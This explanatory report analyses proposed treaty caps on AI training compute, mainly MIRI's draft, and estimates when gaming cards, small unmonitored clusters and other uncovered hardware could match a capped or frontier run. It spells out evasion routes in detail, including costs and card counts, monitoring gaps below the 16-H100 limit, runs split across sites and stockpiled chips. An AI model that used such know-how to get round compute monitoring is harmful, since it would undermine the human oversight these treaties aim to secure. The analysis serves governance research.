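# Growth of uncovered computing power under a treaty cap on AI training

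## What a compute cap covers and what it leaves out

A compute cap is a treaty limit on how much arithmetic anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have drafted one, mainly because they fear that AI systems much more capable than people would escape human control. The drafts share a basic design in which inspectors would monitor the specialised chips and large computing clusters that companies use to train the strongest models, but almost no other hardware.

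The design spares the owners of ordinary computers, but it also means that a cap may become less effective over time. Consumer hardware keeps getting faster and cheaper, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At some point, a determined group might carry out a forbidden training run on machines that no treaty covers. How soon that could happen depends first on where the cap is set, and existing proposals differ on that by a factor of a thousand.

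### How to count a training run

A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of the next word. During a training run, computers make these predictions across an enormous body of text, compare each one with the word that actually followed, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Bhatia (2026) explains in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* that the arithmetic comes down to additions and multiplications, and that their number depends roughly on the size of the model and the quantity of data.

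In AI, "compute" means the processing power that goes into training or running a model. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to stop very large training runs, treats total FLOP as a key determinant of what a model can do.

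Anyone who knows the hardware behind a run can work out its size:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It always falls short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Take 16 of Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that serves as the field's yardstick, and run them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days last 7,776,000 seconds:

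16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The same chips run about twice as fast on coarser 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trains at that precision would get nearly 10^23 FLOP out of the same three months. Number format alone can therefore change the time a cluster needs to reach a cap by about a factor of two.

A cap on single runs normally counts only the final run that produces a model. It therefore also leaves out the experiments that come before, each of which can stay under the limit. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI's use of computing, the final run accounts for a minority of what a developer spends on research computing.

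### Why the drafts regulate chips

For about a decade, developers have found that more computation and more data produce more capable models, a pattern regular enough that the industry speaks of scaling laws. Bhatia's figures for OpenAI's models show how much training computation has grown. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 2018, GPT-2 took about 5 × 10^21 a year later, GPT-3.5 took 2.6 × 10^24 in 2022, and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023.

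Computation is also the ingredient that inspectors can find. The most detailed treaty draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. It argues that verification is possible because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Few companies can make such chips, so a treaty body can track new ones from the factory. The draft proposes finding existing chips through a combination of supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.

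Training methods can't be controlled the way chips can, because an idea can be sent by email. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computation alone would let AI ability keep rising through better algorithms, so their draft also restricts AI research. They think this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. The research restrictions are by far the more controversial half of the plan, and they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. How well the chip limits work depends a good deal on whether the research restrictions work.

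### The limits in the proposals

The idea of a treaty cap goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti that borrows provisions from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of computation anywhere in the world. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on licensing AI development through national regulators, who could shut down a training run or revoke a developer's licence.

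MIRI's draft of November 2025 has these limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and the treaty authorities monitor them.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 provides, whatever the hardware, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

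MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a version from May that keeps all of this and also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a finished model, for instance to make it reason at length or follow instructions. A lower limit makes sense for post-training because the model already benefits from all the computation previously used to train it.

Under Article II of the treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove that intent.

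Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes a different limit, for example 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. The second figure is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The plan would start without a treaty. The US government would ask every company that is based or does business in the country, or uses American-made chips, to stop new runs above the limit, and would then press other countries to follow.

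### A low cap and a freeze

Understanding the difference between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP requires knowing the size of the largest current training runs, which companies do not disclose. Epoch AI estimates it from chip counts and training times, or from model and dataset size, when developers have revealed those figures. Otherwise, it infers the computation from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models of known size. According to its overview, the largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

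Newer models have probably passed that. Bhatia puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at almost 10^27 FLOP. Public information about the hardware is consistent with this estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip ran about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and the run lasted 90 days (a guess) at 40% utilisation, the total would be roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A calculation in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same number by assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 8-bit precision. These estimates are informed guesses that share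 some assumptions, but 10^27 FLOP seems a fair round figure for a frontier run (one as large as the largest yet carried out) in late 2026.

Aguirre's limit would therefore amount to a freeze at today's level. When the essay appeared in 2025, the limit of 10^27 was about twice the largest run then known, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, but the largest runs have since grown to about the limit.

MIRI's cap is about a thousand times lower, below even the compute used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. People could go on using today's strong models, since the draft preserves access to current applications that are safe, but nobody could train a new one even at the 2022 scale. This would set developers back less than the comparison suggests, because they now get much more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two capable open models from 2025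 that took only about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a cap that is too high a far worse mistake than one that is too low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the same uncertainty.

The formula above turns each limit into hardware. The figures below assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

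| Limit on one run | Where it comes from | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: monitoring starts | 3 to 4 | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI: ban on post-training | about 33 | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on training | about 325 | 5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Keep the Future Human: ban on training | about 325,000 | 5,000 years |

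At the 2025 price, 325 H100s cost around $10 million, which a wealthy individual could afford. Buying 325,000 would cost around $10 billion. Almost no one except the largest companies and states could afford that, and that many chips would be hard to hide.

A low cap is much easier to break in secret than a freeze, but breaking it would yield a much weaker model. Uncovered hardware could therefore reach the legal limit before it can repeat a frontier run, possibly many years before.

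The last column shows that a 16-chip cluster would need 5,000 years to repeat a frontier run, but there are two reasons to set the limit for supervision that low. An evader could use more than one cluster, and the FLOP needed for a given ability keeps falling, by a factor of three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The table also shows a gap in monitoring. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can pass the 10^22 threshold in under three weeks. Its owner would then have to seek approval, but no inspector would be on site to notice a failure to do so.

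All of these texts are still proposals. The 2026 publications mostly elaborate on them. MIRI released a summary in May, and a version of the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July. In that version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

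### The hardware outside the cap

Covered hardware means the chips and clusters that a treaty requires someone to register, monitor or limit. Uncovered compute is the total computing power of all other hardware. Under a treaty like MIRI's, uncovered hardware includes gaming graphics cards, personal computers, phones, game consoles, the ordinary servers that host websites and company databases, and AI chips in clusters below the registration limit.

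Of the uncovered hardware, small clusters matter most per machine. Sixteen H100s in one room with fast connections between them are well suited to training AI models, and the draft allows them in an unmonitored building. The authorities would still track new AI chips as they leave the factory, but tracking where a chip went is a much weaker control than checking what it does.

Consumer machines are slower than AI chips but far more numerous. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits a PC with a strong gaming card, but an office laptop without a separate graphics card has far less capacity. If that estimate is right, 50 to 160 gaming PCs have as much computing power as the 16-chip limit allows, so a large internet café could exceed the limit, depending on how the treaty defines a cluster. Phones are slower still. The think tank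 IFP estimates that training GPT-4 on an iPhone 12 would take more than 60,000 years, which implies a speed of about 11 trillion operations per second, or roughly a ninetieth of an H100's.

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. On MIRI's ratio, two to seven million gaming PCs would equal it in raw arithmetic, and gamers own many times that number. Almost none of this hardware could join a common training run today, because the machines belong to millions of different people and home internet connections are slow. Uncovered compute therefore poses little threat despite its enormous total. How long a cap remains effective depends on the share of that compute that one actor could gather and use to train a single model.

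Extending the treaty to consumer computers would directly address the growth in uncovered computing power, but the drafters do not want to do this. MIRI set its thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. Scher and colleagues expect that, if training methods keep improving at the historical rate, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

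## Deciding what counts as matching a capped run

All the graphics cards sold in a year, if joined together, would perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour, while one of the fastest of those cards working alone would need about 500 years. Any estimate of when uncovered hardware could match a capped run therefore depends on what the uncovered run must match, how long it may take, and whose hardware counts.

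### What the run has to match

The lowest target is the cap itself. Runs up to the cap are legal (with approval above 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's draft), but they still matter because a treaty enforces its cap by monitoring hardware. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the limit stay harmless.

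As long as nobody can reach the cap without a monitored cluster, inspectors have a good chance of detecting any attempt to break it. Once a group can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year on unmonitored machines, it can double that total by running them for a second year, with no inspector present. From then on, the cap would depend on intelligence work, whistleblowers and the fear of punishment.

A harder target is to match the FLOP of a frontier run from before the treaty. That amount is about equal to the cap under a freeze at today's level, but up to a thousand times the cap under MIRI's draft. Its exact size is uncertain, but Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the roughly 10^27 FLOP of newer models differ only by a factor of two, which matters little compared with the other choices.

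The treaty's starting date matters more. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, matching the frontier run would take about five times as much compute for each year of delay, while the cap would stay at 10^24. Delay would also mean that stronger models existed when the treaty began.

The third possible target is the ability of the model that a frontier run produced, which is closest to what the drafters care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but they use FLOP as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

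The amount of computation used in training is only a loose guide to a model's capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that other companies had found.

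An evader who used as much computation as a frontier run could still end up with a weaker model, because good training recipes come from experiments that also use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A secret group could hardly run experiments on that scale.

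But it could use whatever methods others had published, and those keep improving. Barnett imagines an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks governing AI through computing power would then probably be infeasible.

The evader also doesn't need to start from scratch. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and no treaty could recall them. The draft sets a lower limit on post-training than on training, 10^23 FLOP, to stop people from greatly improving such models. For an evader who wants a capable model, breaking the post-training limit may matter more than breaking the training cap.

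### How long the run may take

Any computer can reach any number of FLOP if it runs for long enough, so a cap on hardware works partly by making people wait. Scher and colleagues say that their 16-chip limit would make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow". They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. The five-year figure given earlier is based on more cautious assumptions, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, but a patient enough group could wait even that long.

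AI companies have a reason to avoid such long runs, which Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, set out in a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and must choose when to buy hardware and start. Waiting buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If price-performance (the operations per second that a dollar buys) grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts in year S and ends in year T achieves, per dollar, an amount of computation proportional to

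e^(gS) × (T − S)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate at which hardware improves. With g estimated at 0.28, that is about 3.6 years. Better training methods are another reason to start later, and including them shortens the best length to 1.2 years.

Epoch AI later updated the figures. It now estimates that each year hardware improves by 35% and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold. Together, these rates give g = 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of about 6 to 14 months.

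A treaty would change this calculation in the evader's favour, because the more it slowed progress, the more worthwhile a long, slow run would become. If restrictions on research stopped all progress in training methods while chips kept improving by 35% a year, g would fall to 0.3 and the best run length would rise to 3.3 years. If chips stopped improving as well, there would be no reason under the model to delay the start or cut the run short.

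A secret project would also face less commercial pressure to release early, since it has no market share to lose. In the discussion of *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that tests the model on real training runs, a defender of the model concedes that developers mostly weigh the gains from more training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, at least while hardware and methods improve as fast as they have recently. Under a treaty, those improvements might slow.

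Long runs have practical drawbacks. Sevilla and colleagues mention the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose engineers could train on 128 machines for at most a day or two at a time before they had to fix a failure by hand. A long run also gives informants more time to come forward. The examples below assume a one-year run, which is a reasonable middle figure. Halving the length of the run doubles the hardware needed.

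### Counting in gaming cards

The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card, released in January 2025. Nvidia's specifications give several speeds for it. The highest, 3,352 trillion operations per second, applies to very coarse 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip some of the work. For dense 16-bit arithmetic (with nothing skipped), summed at the higher precision that training normally needs, the speed is 209.5 trillion, a sixteenth as much. At 30% utilisation, one card would achieve in a year

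2.1 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 31,600,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

The utilisation is lower than the 40% assumed for H100s because gaming cards exchange data more slowly. The lower figure would still be optimistic for cards in separate buildings.

A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 500 cards for a year, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 250,000, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take half a million. The launch price was $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, so 500 cards would cost about $1 million and 250,000 about $500 million, not counting the computers to put them in. At full power, 500 cards would draw 290 kilowatts and 250,000 would draw 144 megawatts. The larger set would use as much power as a big data centre and be about as hard to hide.

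Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, the same as 100 of the gaming cards. Five such clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, could reach MIRI's cap in a year if their owner could link them. Repeating Grok 4's run in the same time would take 2,500 clusters.

| Hardware | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
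| One RTX 5090 | 2 × 10^21 | 500 years | 250,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 500 RTX 5090s | 10^24 | 1 year | 500 years |
| 250,000 RTX 5090s | 5 × 10^26 | 18 hours | 1 year |
| All graphics cards shipped in a year | about 10^28 | about an hour | 19 days |

Owning each of these cards would be legal, but joining 500 of them would break the treaty. Besides limiting the speed of an unmonitored cluster, MIRI's draft limits its memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which 40 RTX 5090s already have. The rule covers any chips that work together over a network, wherever they are. The owner would therefore be in violation on the first day of the run, long before reaching the FLOP cap. But inspectors don't track gaming cards and might never find out.

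The last row of the table depends on graphics card sales. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, counted 12.0 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025. Peddie's later reports counted 11.5 million in the fourth quarter, 11.8 million in early 2026, and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), for a total of about 48 million over the four quarters.

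Most of those cards are much slower than an RTX 5090. Even the RTX 5080, the next model down, is only about half as fast, so the table uses a tenth of the 5090's speed as a guess for the average card. The sales data are also imperfect. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) notes that Peddie counts cards shipped to sellers rather than cards sold, and questions the quality of the data. These uncertainties matter little for the comparison with a low cap, because 500 cards are about one in every 100,000 shipped. Even if the estimated total were ten times too high, a year's cards would still have enough computing power for about a thousand runs at MIRI's limit.

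### Whose hardware counts

If all the world's uncovered hardware counts, it passed MIRI's cap long ago. A survey by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, described in Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*, put the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, those machines could have done 10^24 operations in under two days at full speed. Video game hardware made up a quarter of the total, and game consoles together had more computing power than the world's supercomputers.

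AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* puts the world's total at the end of 2015 at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that hardware could have matched the computation in even Grok 4's training run in between two weeks and three months. Nobody could have trained Grok 4 in 2015, because the methods did not exist and there was no way to make the world's laptops and consoles work on one model. The world total is easy to estimate, but comparing it with a low cap shows only that the world had enough hardware to match a capped run before anyone proposed the cap.

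The share of computing power under supervision can mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. More concentration makes inspectors' work easier, but Barnett stresses that the absolute number of unmonitored chips also matters, as do Scher and colleagues. The total is so large that inspectors could watch 99.9% of all computing power and still miss enough for a training run at the cap.

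The useful question is therefore what a single actor could do, which depends heavily on the actor's budget. A hobbyist who spends $10,000 on five RTX 5090s could pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold in a year but would take a century to reach 10^24. A rich person could buy 16 H100s for $500,000 and reach 10^24 in five years. A company or criminal group with a few million dollars could comfortably afford 500 gaming cards. Repeating a frontier run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which only large companies, a few billionaires and states could afford.

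States are the most capable evaders. Spreading a run over many sites makes it less efficient, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run split among 20 data centres and judges that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile AI chips before it starts. Those chips would be hidden covered hardware, so growth in consumer hardware doesn't affect that danger, but a state could use both hidden chips and consumer hardware.

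An estimate should focus on the best-placed actor who might be willing to cheat, because once one group had trained a forbidden model, others could copy and use it without repeating the work. The files of the largest open models total about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the first group would need only a tiny part of the hardware on sale. It would be harder to gather that hardware unnoticed and make it work together to train one model.

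## Projecting the growth of uncovered hardware

In 2025, about $1 million would buy the 500 gaming cards that could reach MIRI's cap in a year. The same money will buy more computing power as hardware improves, and the yearly rate of improvement makes a large difference over the life of a treaty. If a dollar buys 20% more computing power each year, it buys six times as much after a decade, and at 50% a year it buys 58 times as much. Published estimates of this rate cover most of that range, largely because researchers have counted different hardware in different ways.

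### How to fit a growth rate

To estimate a growth rate, researchers list chips with their release dates, speeds and prices, and look for a steady trend. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, apply the usual formula to 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Y is the quantity of interest, such as operations per second per dollar, t is the date in years, and α sets the starting level. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary regression can fit. The slope gives both a yearly rate and a doubling time:

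yearly growth = e^β − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / β

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 graphics chips (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a β of about 0.28, or growth of 33% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which corresponds to growth of 36% to 29% a year.

After ten years, the two ends of that interval would give a 22-fold and a 13-fold improvement. The real uncertainty is much larger, because the interval reflects only how far individual chips scatter around the trend line. It doesn't account for the possibility that the researchers picked the wrong chips or the wrong measure, or that the trend won't continue.

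The choice of number format alone can change projected growth several-fold. Epoch AI discusses a 2019 study by Bergal in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Over a decade, the slowest rate gives a fivefold improvement and the fastest a 47-fold one. Epoch AI has little confidence in the fastest rate, which is based on only nine data points.

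The estimated growth rate also depends on which chips are counted. In the 2022 data, the chips that AI researchers commonly used improved by 40% a year, against 33% for graphics chips in general. Epoch AI thinks part of the difference may come from AI labs spending more to get the best chips, rather than from faster improvement in the technology.

Prices are the weakest part of the data. Launch prices are easy to look up, but shops may charge more, and large customers negotiate in private. Google and Amazon get the chips they design at close to production cost, so their hardware looks cheaper than anything an outsider could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust their prices for inflation. US inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period they studied, so an adjustment would add three or four percentage points to their growth rates.

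### Speed, price-performance and total computing power

The speed of each chip, the computing power a dollar buys, and the total computing power of all chips in use grow at different rates, and a news story about how fast chips are improving may refer to any of the three.

Speed per chip, the measure that gets the most attention, has grown by 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic according to Epoch AI, and by 62% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT. The MIT figure is higher partly because it covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips, and partly because it includes the gains from tensor cores in the trend. Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and AI training consists mostly of such multiplication.

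But launch prices in the same data also rose by 15% a year, so price-performance grew by only 41% a year. A treaty like MIRI's limits the total speed of a cluster, however many chips it contains, so faster chips don't by themselves let anyone own more computing power, though they do make a given amount easier to house and connect.

Total computing power depends on how much people spend and how much computing power each dollar buys. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the AI computing power added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the world now has the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If each dollar buys about 49% more computing power every year, as Epoch AI's latest data suggest, spending must be growing by about 68% a year to produce that 2.5-fold growth.

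Consumer hardware has had no such boom. Peddie's quarterly counts of graphics card shipments have changed little since mid-2025. With shipments flat, the total computing power of gaming cards can grow only as the average card gets faster.

For an evader who buys hardware, the most important measure is price-performance, because it determines how much computing power a given budget can buy. Total computing power would matter more to a state that seized its citizens' machines or a criminal who hijacked other people's.

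### What the data show

Epoch AI has estimated the growth rate of price-performance several times, and its estimates have risen. Its 2022 estimate was 33% a year. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the rate for AI chips at 39% a year, with a 90% interval of 27% to 54%, based on 33 chips at 32-bit precision. For graphics chips in general, the rate was still about 32%.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It uses a different method, which weights each of 24 AI chips by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The method also multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so that doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

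Three years is a short period for measuring a trend in chips, because most improvement comes with new generations. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Part of that jump may be of little use for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the newest Blackwell chip is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit speed would still show up as a gain after the adjustment for precision.

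However, a longer comparison supports the high figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also a gain of 49% a year. The P100 had no tensor cores, so the comparison includes the whole gain from introducing them.

These figures all come mainly from chips that a treaty would cover. Gaming cards are a better guide to uncovered hardware, and Nvidia's specifications and launch prices allow a rough check. The top card of September 2020, the RTX 3090, cost $1,499 and did 71 trillion 16-bit operations per second when summing at the precision that training needs. The RTX 4090 of October 2022 did 165 trillion for $1,599, and the RTX 5090 does 209.5 trillion for $1,999. After inflation, speed per dollar improved by about 26% a year from 2020 to 2025, but nearly all of that gain came with the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 offered only about 8% more speed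 per dollar than the RTX 4090 had more than two years earlier, although it has a third more memory and can read it 78% faster.

Hilbert and López tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007 and found that the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. They later revised some of the 2007 figures slightly (Hilbert and López, 2012). Their survey is the closest thing to a direct measurement of uncovered compute, but it covers the decades in which computers spread from offices into most homes in rich countries. That spread can't be repeated, so 58% is too high a rate to project forward.

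The other count is the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. Data Center Knowledge's *Top500* (2020) reports that their combined speed grew a thousandfold every 11 years until 2013, or about 87% a year. Growth then slowed. TOP500 (2018) gives a total of 1.21 exaflop/s (1.21 × 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers) for June 2018, and the total reached 19.57 exaflop/s by November 2026, which is growth of 39% a year.

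Growth looks weaker in the most recent year. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives a total of 14.99 exaflop/s for November 2025, so the total grew by 31% in the following year, and one Chinese machine, LineShine, contributed nearly half of the increase. In the last six months the total rose by 4.4%. The November list had 27 new machines, the fewest since TOP500 began in 1993.

Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware, and that most of them never appear on the list. The list's slowdown therefore does not mean that chip technology has stalled. The list has always had gaps, because owners have to submit a test result. The Next Platform (2025) names machines at Chinese national laboratories and the University of Illinois whose operators had refused to submit one. Most of the supercomputers on the list are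 also too big for a treaty to leave uncovered. Even the slowest of the 500 matches more than 40 H100s on 64-bit arithmetic.

| What grew | Source | Sample | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, 32-bit | Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics chips, 2006–2021 | 33% (29–36%) | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 39% (27–54%) | 2.1 years |
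| Price-performance, adjusted for precision | Epoch AI, latest | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years |
| Price-performance, 16-bit, before inflation | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Price-performance, 16-bit | Nvidia's specifications | 3 top gaming cards, 2020–2025 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Total general-purpose computing power | Hilbert and López | World, 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years |
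| Total supercomputer speed, 64-bit | TOP500 | 500 machines, 2018–2026 | 39% | 2.1 years |

### What could slow the growth

For decades, manufacturers made chips both faster and cheaper by shrinking the transistors, the tiny switches that chips use to compute. Shrinking them further has become harder. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, listed this difficulty as one suspected cause of the slowdown in supercomputer progress, but noted that nobody had found a definitive cause.

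Nvidia's largest chips now approach the maximum area that a factory's equipment can print in one piece, so since 2024 the company has joined two pieces of silicon into one chip. This raises speed per chip but improves price-performance much less, because the buyer pays for both pieces.

Power consumption has also risen, though more slowly than speed. Nvidia's top data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and draws 1,100 today. According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chips' operations per watt have grown 26% a year, doubling about every three years. An RTX 5090 running at full power for a year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs around $750, which is already large next to the card's price of $1,999. If chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient, electricity will eventually be the main expense.

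Memory may be the more serious limit. A chip can only calculate as fast as numbers reach it, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory) has grown by 23% a year, against 62% for the speed of 16-bit calculations. After a decade, chips can therefore do about 17 times as many operations for each byte they read or write. Programmers can partly compensate by using each number many times once it arrives, and training allows more of this than most tasks.

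Memory improved more slowly per dollar, with bandwidth growing by only 8% a year and capacity by 9%, before adjusting for inflation. For chips with the kind of memory that gaming cards use, capacity per dollar grew by 11% a year and bandwidth by 5%. A training run that depended entirely on memory would get cheaper only at these rates, however fast the arithmetic improved.

The gains from lower precision will run out. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with using 32-bit numbers, using 16-bit numbers on tensor cores made the same chip about 8 times as fast on average, while 8-bit numbers made it 13 times as fast and 4-bit numbers 18 times. These speed-ups were equivalent to between three and nine years of ordinary progress, but a developer can get each of them only once. Training often needs higher precision than running a finished model, because rounding errors make the model worse.

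Someone who now trains at 16 bits could halve the precision twice, to 4 bits. If each halving doubled the speed, both would add about 15% a year over a decade and nothing after that. Epoch AI estimates that raw speed, excluding gains from new formats or tensor cores, grows only about 20% a year.

### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor. The same few companies make both this and the ordinary memory in PCs, but high-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much of a factory's silicon per gigabyte. As AI companies bought more of it, ordinary memory became scarce. Retail prices for PC memory more than doubled within a few months in late 2025, and that December Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced that it would give up its consumer brand to concentrate on larger customers.

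The memory shortage has lasted into late 2026, and it affects gaming cards as well as PCs, since an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of its own memory. Shops have often charged far more than the list price for the card. At $3,000, it would deliver about a third less speed per dollar than the RTX 4090 did at its launch in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. Price-performance for top gaming cards has stalled or fallen.

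The shortage is probably not the whole reason. The RTX 5090 improved performance per dollar only slightly when it came out, well before memory prices rose. Nvidia has not replaced it in almost two years, but it took longer than that to replace the RTX 4090. Shipments of graphics cards also held up.

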